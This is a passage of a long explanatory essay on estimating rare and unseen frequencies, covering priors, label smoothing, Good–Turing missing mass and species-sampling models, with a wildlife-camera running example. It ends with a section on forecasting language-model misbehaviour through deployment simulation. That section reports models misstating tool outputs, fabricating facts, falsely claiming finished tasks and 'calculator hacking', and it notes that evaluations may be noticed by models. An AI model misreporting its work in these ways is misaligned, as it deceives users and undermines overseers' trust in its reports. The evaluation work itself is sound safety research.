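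Their remedy is to average over all possible pseudo-counts, with weights that make every value of the entropy about equally likely before any data are seen. The observed counts then determine which pseudo-counts contribute most to the average. A small pseudo-count allows a closer fit to the data, but it also permits a wider variety of distributions and so gives each a lower probability. This trade-off normally keeps the average from reducing to the raw frequencies, which would be overfitting.

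In tests with 1,000 categories and 30 observations, the relative error in the entropy was about 10% for three distributions of the kind the prior assumes. Estimates from fixed pseudo-counts were too far off to fit on the same charts until there were more than 100 observations. The method also worked when the researchers added 1,000 categories that never occurred. It was less accurate on frequencies that followed Zipf's law, where the second most common category is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 100 to 1,000 observations, those estimates were about two standard deviations off. In Hausser and Strimmer's simulations, the method was among the three best entropy estimators, but their own estimator ran about 1,000 times faster.

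This result is about estimating one number, the entropy. Thirty photographs may be enough to estimate how uneven a community of animals is, but not to estimate the frequency of each of a thousand species. Nemenman and colleagues had less reason to expect reliable estimates of individual frequencies when a distribution differs from those the prior assumes.

Priors considered neutral can cause similar trouble elsewhere. In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2023) fitted models of radioactive decay to 26 noisy measurements. Jeffreys' prior gave a reasonable fit with 3 parameters, but with 26 it pulled the result about 20 standard deviations away from the best fit to the data. They instead recommend a prior that depends on how much data the experiment will collect.

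### What "entropic prior" can mean

Feldman recommended favouring more even frequencies. Some priors called "entropic" do this, but others do the opposite or apply to something other than frequencies.

In maximum-entropy statistics, an entropic prior usually contains the factor e^(−αD), where D is the KL divergence from a reference distribution and α sets how much confidence to place in that reference. If the reference is an even distribution, D is the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy, so the prior favours even distributions. This limits overfitting, as Feldman intended, but adds error if the true frequencies are extreme.

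*Structure discovery in conditional probability distributions via an entropic prior* (Brand, 1998) uses a prior proportional to e^(−H), where H is the entropy, so it favours uneven distributions. Brand wanted to simplify models with more parameters than the data can support, by driving poorly supported parameters towards zero and then deleting them. For the counts 17, 3 and 0, the most probable frequencies under this prior are 86.1%, 13.9% and 0%. If no aardvarks live at the site and the true frequencies are 90%, 10% and 0%, the excess loss is 0.010 bits, lower than for any rule in the table. But if even one aardvark turns up, the loss is infinite.

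Brand tested the prior on hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence as the output of unseen states that follow one another with certain probabilities. On recordings of sign-language gestures, the prior didn't improve held-out results for models that began with five states, thought to be about the right number, but it improved those for models that began with 20 by about 1.8 bits per data point. Brand also trained 100-state models on the opening of the paper itself and had them predict the next character in the rest. The model with the entropic prior was right 27% of the time, even though training had deleted more than 90% of its parameters. The conventional model was right 12% of the time.

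A preference for low entropy can also reduce overfitting caused by a model having too many parts, but it is a poor way to estimate how often an unseen animal will appear. Brand also advises against deleting parameters in a model that will keep learning from a changing process, because a parameter that is nearly zero now may be needed later. This advice applies to a wildlife classifier in a changing reserve.

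The estimate depends on which summary of the updated distribution is reported, as well as on the sign of the entropy term. Brand reports the peak, whereas the pseudo-count rules above use the mean. With a weak prior in favour of evenness, proportional to e^H, and counts of 17, 3 and 0, the peak gives the aardvark a frequency of about one in a billion, which is useless in practice, but the mean is close to Laplace's 4.3%.

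The name "entropic prior" is also used in choosing between whole hypotheses. Bayesian comparison ordinarily penalises vague hypotheses. A hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over a million outcomes gives each one millionth, so it loses heavily to a hypothesis that put all its probability on the outcome that occurred. *Entropic Priors and Bayesian Model Selection* (Brewer and Francis, 2009) shows how an entropic prior weakens this penalty.

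Brewer and Francis give the example of a lottery with a million tickets, won by number 263,878. One hypothesis is that the draw was fair, and another, proposed after the draw, is that someone rigged it for exactly that ticket. If both start out equally likely, the result makes rigging a million times more likely than a fair draw, which is absurd. Brewer and Francis start from the prediction one would have made before specifying either hypothesis, that each ticket was equally likely to win. They multiply each hypothesis's prior by e^S, where S is the entropy of its predictions relative to that starting point. The fair draw keeps its full prior because its predictions match the starting point, while the rigged draw's prior shrinks by a factor of a million, so the two hypotheses end up equally likely.

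The physicist E. T. Jaynes had reached the same answer by counting the million ways to rig the lottery, one for each ticket, and giving each a millionth of the prior for rigging. The entropic version is useful when nobody can list the alternatives. It protects against a form of overfitting in which someone tailors a hypothesis to the data, but it depends on an honest starting prediction. If a credible tip-off had already given ticket 263,878 a 50% chance of winning, the corrections for the two hypotheses would cancel, and the draw would again favour rigging by about a million to one.

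Bickel (2020), in *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors*, argues for the opposite correction, which strengthens the penalty on vague hypotheses. It multiplies priors by e^(−S), where S is here the ordinary entropy of a hypothesis's predictions. In one example, a mechanism randomly makes a die with 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 sides. Bickel reasons that more complex dice need more coincidences, so the prior for the 4-sided die rises from 20% to 37%, and the prior for the 20-sided die falls from 20% to 7%. Bickel exempts priors that describe known physical variation, such as how often servals appear at different reserves. Whether to increase or reduce the penalty on vagueness therefore depends on where the hypotheses came from, and neither correction determines how far the reserve should flatten its species counts.

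### Penalties on confident outputs

Developers of neural networks often encourage entropy elsewhere, in the network's individual predictions. With *label smoothing*, they mix each training label with an even distribution. If the smoothing is 10% and there are 20 species, a photograph labelled "serval" has a target of 90.5% for serval and 0.5% for each other species. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) shows algebraically that the smoothed loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary log loss and a penalty for departing from an even output. A *confidence penalty* works more directly, by subtracting a multiple of the output's entropy from the loss.

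Averaged over the training set, smoothed labels resemble flattened frequencies, with servals going from 1% to 1.4% and impala from 60% to 54.5%. But smoothing labels and flattening the prior can have opposite effects on individual photographs. The reserve's classifier gave the ambiguous picture a 0.30 probability of serval. Flattening the prior from 1% to 1.4% raises this to 0.38. A network that learned the smoothed labels perfectly would lower it to 0.275, because smoothing pulls every probability towards 1/20. For a clear picture with a probability of 0.999, flattening the prior changes almost nothing, but smoothing reduces the probability to 0.904. The smoothing also stays at 10% however much data the developers collect, whereas the effect of a pseudo-count fades.

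Smoothing should therefore help where a network is overconfident, and recent results on language models support this. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three models to follow instructions, with and without 10% smoothing, on three sets of training data. They gave the models three multiple-choice tests and measured the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. Smoothing reduced this error in all 27 comparisons. For Mistral-7B trained on one of the datasets, it fell from 9.6 percentage points to 2.8 on a general-knowledge test. Accuracy never changed by much more than a percentage point, so there is little sign that smoothing helped the models generalise to new questions.

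The benefit shrank for smaller versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' large vocabulary and small internal representation, which prevent them from concentrating probability enough to become very overconfident. Smoothing corrects only overconfidence, so it had little to correct in these models. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that rewarding entropy might also counteract the overconfidence models acquire when training rewards them for agreeing with users, but this is a proposal, not an experimental result.

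Confidence penalties have had some success on wildlife photographs. *MaxEnt Loss* (Neo, Winkler and Chen, 2024) trained classifiers on the iWildCam data and tested them under the benchmark's built-in shift. Ordinary log loss gave a calibration error of 30.6 points. Focal loss, which in effect adds an entropy term, reduced it to 20.8 without lowering accuracy. The paper's own method also constrains the average of the predicted class numbers. Its best version reached 20.0, but the difference from focal loss is well within the variation between runs. The class numbers are arbitrary labels for species, so it isn't clear why their average should carry useful information. Even an error of 20.0 points would leave the predicted probabilities badly overstated.

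An even target also discards information about which mistakes are reasonable. Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025) object in *Label Smoothing++* that uniform smoothing treats all the wrong classes alike. For a picture of a serval, for example, the target gives 0.5% to both leopard and impala. Their version fixes the target for the correct class and lets the network learn how to divide the remainder among the wrong classes. They report less overconfidence and better generalisation on several datasets.

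A reserve that wants to send doubtful photographs to a ranger needs a classifier that is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. A classifier can be well calibrated on average and still fail at this. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image classifiers with different amounts of smoothing. They found that more smoothing made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even where it improved accuracy. When they allowed only 1% errors among the accepted images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed models could accept almost none.

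Their explanation is that, during training, smoothing lowers the network's highest score more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, so errors end up looking relatively confident. Rescaling each image's scores by their overall size after training recovered most of the lost performance.

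## How much probability to keep for conditions never seen

Pseudo-counts spread probability over a list of species, so the result depends on the list. A reserve without a complete list can still estimate how much probability belongs to species it hasn't photographed yet. Suppose its 1,000 photographs show 47 species, of which ten appear exactly once and four exactly twice. The *missing mass* is the total probability of all species that do not appear in the sample. The Good–Turing method estimates it from the *singletons*, the species that appear exactly once:

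missing mass ≈ singletons ÷ photographs = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break German ciphers in the Second World War. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same estimate to false statements by language models. The reserve could use the estimate to keep 1% for an "unknown species" category and multiply its other frequencies by 0.99.

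### Why singletons measure what is missing

We can estimate the chance that the next photograph shows a new species by setting aside each of the 1,000 photographs in turn and checking whether its species appears among the other 999. A singleton species doesn't, so its photograph would have been a discovery. This happens for ten of the photographs, so the chance is about 1%.

Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012) give a short proof in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*. If a species makes up a share p of the photographs, the chance that n photographs miss it and the next one shows it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one of the n photographs shows it is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which differs from the first expression only by a factor of 1 − p. That factor is close to 1 for rare species, and common species add almost nothing when either expression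 is summed over all species. The total difference makes the estimate too high on average by at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points here.

This works because a species like the aardvark, with a true share of 0.1%, is about as likely to appear exactly once in 1,000 photographs as not at all. So for every such species missing from the sample, there should be roughly one that appears in it exactly once.

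The probability kept for unseen species has to be taken from the species seen, and the rarest of these should have theirs cut by the largest proportion. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) points out that the observed frequency of a species that appears in a sample is too high on average. In samples that contain at least one aardvark, the aardvark's observed frequency averages 0.16%. The general Good–Turing formula estimates the total probability of all species seen k times as (k + 1) × (number of species seen k + 1 times) ÷ n. In the reserve, ten species were seen once and four were seen twice, so the estimated total for the ten singletons is 2 × 4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8%, or 0.08% each instead of the observed 0.1%.

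All of this assumes that the photographs are independent. If the camera takes bursts of three, a species that visited once appears three times, so no species appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. The reserve should count visits instead. With 333 visits and ten species that visited only once, the estimated missing mass would be about 3%. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, similarly argues that because butterflies of the same species cluster together, days of collecting are more plausibly independent than individual specimens.

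### How far off the estimate could be

Bubeck and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any set of true frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is no more than

singletons ÷ n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) ÷ n)

and no less than the estimate minus the same margin and a further 1/n. At 95% confidence and 1,000 photographs, the margin is 16 percentage points. The reserve can therefore be confident only that the missing mass lies between zero and 17%. It would need about 255,000 independent photographs to bring the margin down to one point.

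The typical error is much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case expected squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, or an error of about 2.5 points at this sample size. The error comes close to that worst case when about 1,200 species are equally common and over 400 of them are singletons, but the reserve has only ten singletons. If we treat the counts of different species as independent, the standard error is roughly √(singletons + 2 × species seen twice) ÷ n, or 0.42 points. That suggests a range of about 0.2% to 1.8%, although with so few singletons the range is only a rough approximation.

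An error of 0.42 percentage points is small compared with 100% but large compared with 1%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the true frequencies, no estimator's error as a fraction of the true value is guaranteed to shrink to zero as the sample grows.

### One species named in advance

A ranger may want to know how common aardvarks could be if none appear in 1,000 photographs. If aardvarks make up a share p of the photographs, the chance that 1,000 photographs show none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is 0.30%, so the ranger can say with 95% confidence that the share is at most 0.3%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound for n photographs is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 333 independent visits, the bound would be 0.9%.

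The 0.3% bound applies to a single species that the ranger named before looking at the counts, whereas the missing mass of 1% covers all unseen species together, so the two figures are consistent. For example, ten unseen species at 0.1% each would add up to 1%, and each would be below the 0.3% bound from the rule of three. The Good–Turing figure is the relevant one for estimating how often the reserve's classifier will encounter an animal it has no category for.

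### Priors that expect new species

A Bayesian can include novelty in the prior itself. The *Chinese restaurant process* imagines customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables, where each customer is a photograph and each table a species. A new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with a weight of θ. After n photographs:

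- a species seen m times has a probability of m ÷ (θ + n);
- a new species has a probability of θ ÷ (θ + n).

So θ acts as a pseudo-count for "something new". The expected number of species after n photographs is the sum of the chances of a new species at each step, which is roughly θ × ln(1 + n/θ). With θ = 10, the expected number after 1,000 photographs is about 47, and the next photograph has a 0.99% chance of showing a new species. Both figures fit the reserve's sample well.

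The *Pitman–Yor process* adds a discount, α, between 0 and 1. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, 2022) explains that the process subtracts α from the count of each observed species and adds it to the weight for new species. If a sample of n observations contains k species, the probability that the next observation is a new species is (θ + kα) ÷ (θ + n), and the probability that it is a particular species already seen m times is (m − α) ÷ (θ + n). Each discovery therefore makes further discoveries a little more likely than they would otherwise have been. The expected number of species eventually grows in proportion to n^α, whereas in the Chinese restaurant process, where α is zero, it grows only with the logarithm of n.

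The table compares two priors that expect almost the same number of species after 1,000 photographs.

| Photographs | Species expected (θ = 10, α = 0) | Chance next is new | Species expected (θ = 0.25, α = 0.5) | Chance next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 9.1% | 14 | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 47 | 0.99% | 46 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 70 | 0.10% | 147 | 0.74% |
| 100,000 | 93 | 0.01% | 467 | 0.23% |

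Under the first prior, taking ten times as many photographs adds about 23 species to those seen and cuts the chance of a new species by a factor of ten. Under the second, it multiplies the number of species seen by about three and cuts the chance of a new one by a factor of only about three. Which prior is right matters a lot to a reserve that plans to run its classifier for years.

We can't settle this from the number of species in 1,000 photographs, but the number of singletons helps. The second prior expects about 23 singletons, and the reserve has ten. Eriksson estimates α as the number of singletons divided by the number of species, which gives 10 ÷ 47 = 0.21. This estimate is unreliable, because a process with θ = 10 and α = 0 would also produce about ten singletons and 47 species at this sample size. Balocchi and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, estimates of α approach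 the true value as the sample grows, but θ cannot be determined precisely however large the sample.

Neither process may describe a reserve well. Both assume an endless supply of species and have at most two parameters for fitting the curve of discoveries. *Bayesian nonparametric modelling of sequential discoveries* (2020) finds the Pitman–Yor process too restrictive for many real cases, including the number of fungus species in a set of DNA sequences. In the Chinese restaurant process, once θ is fixed, the probability of a new species also does not depend on the number of singletons. If the reserve had 23 singletons, Good–Turing would give 2.3%, but the process with θ = 10 would still give 0.99%. A fitted prior is therefore worth checking against the Good–Turing figure before it is used.

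### Improving on Good–Turing

Lee and Böhme showed that the expected missing mass is almost exactly an alternating sum over the expected numbers of species seen once, twice, three times and so on. The Good–Turing estimate is the first term. At the reserve, adding the second term would lower the estimate from 1% to 0.9992%, so correcting the bias hardly matters. Chance variation in the number of species seen once is a larger source of error, and Lee and Böhme's nearly unbiased estimator had about the same squared error as Good–Turing.

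The expected missing mass can be written in many equivalent ways, each of which leads to a different estimator. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate formulas and keeps the best, to search for an estimator with a low estimated error on the sample at hand. In simulations with 200 categories and six kinds of distribution, the squared error of the estimators it found averaged 74% of Good–Turing's with 100 observations, 77% with 200 and 84% with 400. A search took about seven minutes.

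Reducing squared error by a fifth would lower the reserve's typical error by only about a tenth, from 0.42 points to about 0.38. The search also relies on Good–Turing estimates of the true frequencies to evaluate candidate estimators. With 100 observations from the most uneven distribution, the new estimators were slightly worse on average. An estimator tuned to that distribution also became far more variable when Lee and Böhme applied it to one with equal frequencies.

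*Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) addresses the larger problem of estimating every frequency at once. The Good–Turing formula can give erratic results for individual species. For example, if no species appears exactly eight times, the formula assigns a probability of zero to every species seen seven times. Users therefore smooth the counts first or switch to raw frequencies for common species, and they have to decide how to do this.

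Han and colleagues' method learns a prior from the counts. It treats each species' expected count as a draw from one unknown distribution and finds the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. It then estimates each species' frequency as the average that this prior implies for its count. Species with higher counts always get higher estimates, and the user doesn't have to choose a pseudo-count.

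Their benchmark is the best estimator that knows the true frequencies but not which frequency belongs to which species. They proved that the new method's excess log loss over this benchmark shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3), which is close to the fastest possible rate. For a common version of Good–Turing, the worst-case excess shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/2). The new method also did better than Good–Turing over a wide range of sample sizes on the words of *Hamlet* and *The Fellowship of the Ring*, and on US census data with up to 162,254 surnames. On simulated power-law frequencies, Good–Turing did better at first, but the new method overtook it as the sample grew.

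Another test used a prior learned from the whole of *Hamlet* to estimate word frequencies in 38 other plays from a fifth of each text. It beat Good–Turing on 32 plays and a prior learned from the play itself on 18. The *Hamlet* prior did not transfer to Tolkien. Similarly, a prior learned at one well-surveyed wildlife reserve may help at a similar reserve but mislead at a very different one.

The method still requires a list of possible species, because it needs to know how many there are. Han and colleagues found that it can in principle give unseen species an exponentially small probability. Their proof adds a small constant to prevent this. They left the constant out of their experiments because it made little difference there, but a reserve concerned about rare species has good reason to keep it.

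### How far ahead one can predict new species

The missing mass is the probability that the next photograph shows a new species. The reserve should expect about one new species in the next 100 photographs, but fewer than 100 in the next 10,000, because each discovery lowers the missing mass.

Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the classic example. The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and a colleague named Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a formula that alternately adds and subtracts these numbers:

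118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

For a return trip t times as long as the original trip, the formula multiplies the first number by t, the second by t², the third by t³ and so on. This works for t up to 1. If Corbet had planned to return for four years, t would be 2, and the same fifteen numbers would predict 8,388 new species. Leaving out the fifteenth number would change the prediction to −188,220.

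Orlitsky and colleagues cut the sum off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, so that the large positive and negative errors mostly cancel. They prove that this gives accurate predictions for t up to a multiple of log n, and that no method can predict accurately beyond that limit without assumptions about the true frequencies. The limit grows slowly with n, so t can be only about twice as large with a million photographs as with a thousand.

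Longer forecasts need an assumption about how rare the rare species are. Eriksson assumes that their frequencies follow a power law. If S is the number of species seen so far, the predicted number of new ones is S × ((1 + t)^α − 1). With α = 0.21, the reserve's next 9,000 photographs would show about 30 more species. The Chinese restaurant process with θ = 10 predicts 23, and the difference comes entirely from the assumptions.

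Estimating the total number of species is even harder, because any number of extremely rare ones could share a small missing mass. Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, simulated 1,000 draws from 1,000 possible outcomes with very uneven probabilities. The 859 outcomes that never appeared in the sample had a combined probability of only 4.7%.

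### Blind-spot mass

The missing mass covers only species with no photographs, but a classifier may also do badly on a species with two or three. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) define the blind-spot mass as the total probability of all conditions with fewer than τ examples in the sample. With τ = 1, it equals the missing mass.

They applied it to recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and to 275 hospital admissions, which they grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. In both datasets, about 95% of the probability belonged to conditions with fewer than five examples. They conclude that machine learning systems in use generally have such gaps in coverage.

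The abstract describes the calculation as Good–Turing estimation, but the methods section estimates each condition's probability by its observed frequency and adds up these frequencies for all conditions below the threshold. A condition with no examples has an observed frequency of zero, so for τ = 1 the result is always zero. At the reserve, this method would estimate the missing mass as 0%, while Good–Turing gives 1%.

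For higher thresholds, the general Good–Turing formula gives the share of examples in conditions seen at most τ times, while the plug-in calculation gives the share in conditions seen fewer than τ times. The plug-in figure is therefore too low by the share of examples in conditions seen exactly τ times. In the hospital data, 95% corresponds to 261 of the 275 admissions. The other 14 belong to diagnoses with at least five admissions each, and at most one of those diagnoses can have exactly five, so Good–Turing would give either 94.9% or 96.7%. The mistake hardly affects the headline figure, but the method as described can't measure the probability of conditions that are entirely missing from the data.

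The figure of 95% depends much more on how finely the researchers divided the conditions. The sensor data cover only 12 activities in 1,674 short recordings, and even backward falls have 122 recordings. The blind spots appeared once Pal and colleagues split the activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement. In a second sensor dataset, they increased the number of conditions from 14 to 44 and then 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. With fine enough divisions, every recording becomes its own condition and the blind-spot mass reaches 100%. The agreement between the hospital and wristband figures is therefore weak evidence of a general law, because different categories would have changed either figure.

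A model doesn't necessarily fail on conditions with few examples. A classifier that has seen impala at 30 cameras may recognise them well at a 31st. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into accuracy on well-covered conditions and accuracy on the rest, each weighted by how probable those conditions are. This split holds for any classifier, but it limits overall accuracy only if accuracy on the rest is low. If a classifier is right 98% of the time on well-covered conditions and 90% of the time on the others, its overall accuracy is still 90.4% when the blind-spot mass is 95%. Blind-spot mass is most useful for comparing conditions under one fixed set of categories, to decide where to collect more data.

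Researchers can also replace categories with a measure of similarity. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) treats an input as new if it is farther than a chosen distance from every example in the sample. It estimates the probability that the next input will be new as the share of examples that have no other example within that distance. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies how to estimate how often new observations will resemble values seen exactly once, or any other fixed number of times. Yi proves that overlap between the neighbourhoods of different values increases the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. Someone still has to choose the distance, which can be so small that every photograph counts as new or so large that none does.

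### When the cameras move

All these methods assume that future inputs will come from the same source as the sample. Suppose the reserve has 10,000 photographs from cameras at a waterhole, with no singletons among them. The estimated missing mass is zero, and the true missing mass at the waterhole is probably close to zero. If the reserve then moves half its cameras to a rocky hill, they may photograph antelope that never visit the waterhole, and the reserve could not have predicted how often from the old counts.

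*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes the same limitation in AI systems that search for new knowledge. Such a system generates candidates, such as proofs, checks them, and retrains on those it accepts, so the source changes with every round. Good–Turing applied to one batch estimates the probability that the current generator's next output is not in that batch. It doesn't estimate the probability that the output is valid and was not found in any earlier round, because a batch full of singletons may be made up of invalid candidates or results from previous rounds.

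Pal and colleagues present it as an advantage that developers can calculate the blind-spot mass before deployment. The calculation works only if the sample is unfiltered and deployment resembles it. The reserve's sample excludes vehicles, so the 1% covers unseen animals but not trucks, even if trucks pass the cameras every day. To estimate the full novelty rate, π, the reserve needs inputs from the deployed cameras.

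## Estimating deployment frequencies before and after release

When a company replaces one version of a chatbot with another, most of its users stay and go on asking similar things. The company can therefore treat their recent conversations as a sample of future inputs and test the new model on them before release. Once a system is in use, its developers can also estimate how often different conditions occur from the inputs it receives, even if nobody labels them.

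### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a test of this kind called *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used it to forecast how often new language models would misbehave. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
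2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model, and count the share of replies it marks. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

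The rate of misbehaviour depends on what users ask and on how the model responds:

rate = Σ (frequency of a kind of request) × (chance that the model misbehaves on it)

Deployment simulation uses old traffic to estimate how often each kind of request occurs, then replays those conversations with the new model to measure how likely it is to respond badly. A conventional safety test with hand-picked difficult prompts measures only that likelihood, and only for a few kinds of request. Replayed conversations also look like ordinary use, so the model is less likely to notice that it is being tested.

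Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful responses to vulnerable users, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the rates describe only part of the models' use.

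The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How close the forecasts came

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

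| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this category was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate rose.

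Both columns of real rates come from the same graders as the forecasts. The median error therefore measures how well two sets of grader counts agree. If the graders overlook half of all fabricated facts, both the forecast and the "real" rate will be too low.

The forecasts were better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases across the three newer models, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 of these cases (92%) and the existing tests in seven (54%). Three of the existing tests' six misses were ties, because no model had failed any of the prompts about extremism. Without those three cases, the gap narrows to nine out of ten for the forecasts and seven out of ten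 for the existing tests.

Overall, the simulation did no better than the simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, its log loss was lower in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly higher on average, mostly because of calculator hacking and fabricated facts. OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight. But developers don't know in advance which rates will change that much, and a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories.

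Before release, developers can see where the simulation predicts a large change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. According to the published figures, the forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than the old rate was in only four of the eight. Forecasts of the direction of change did better, partly because they compare the simulated rates of two models, so a constant bias in the simulation cancels out. Developers would therefore do well to compare simulations with each other before comparing them with real rates.

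The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have discovered it before release. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns only one, fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new types of misbehaviour. They calculate that the search would have found any new type occurring in at least one in 35,000 replies. A type that common would appear 20 times on average in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The calculation assumes that the search never misses a type with ten or more examples.

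OpenAI puts the simulation's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages could easily contain no example, just as a sample of 1,000 photographs can contain no aardvark.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' requests have changed or because the test environment was unrealistic. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and on conversations from its own. They measured the effect of changed requests by comparing the simulated rates on the two sets, and the effect of the test environment by comparing the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations with its real rate.

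Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfectly realistic environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since corrected it.

Tool use is harder to reproduce because the files, programs and network services that a coding agent uses may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In an experiment with about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services.

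They then showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge, so a stronger judge might still find differences.

The age of the conversations may matter too. Williams and colleagues drew them from a long period to cover more kinds of use. They later found that, for the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model than it did between successive models. This suggests using only the most recent weeks. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods.

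Changed inputs caused only modest errors between successive GPT-5 models, but these models had much the same users and features. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will send it requests that the old conversations don't contain. Like the reserve that moves its cameras, the company then lacks data from the new conditions.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside the company can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing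 would be right 50% of the time.

Some forecasts were much less accurate than these averages suggest. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six categories most closely tied to tools and multi-step work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages.

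Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the WildChat conversations at roughly the same rate as in deployment, although nobody had seen that behaviour when the conversations were written. Old inputs can expose a new fault in a model if they resemble the inputs that trigger it, but they are much less useful for faults that depend on new kinds of work.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

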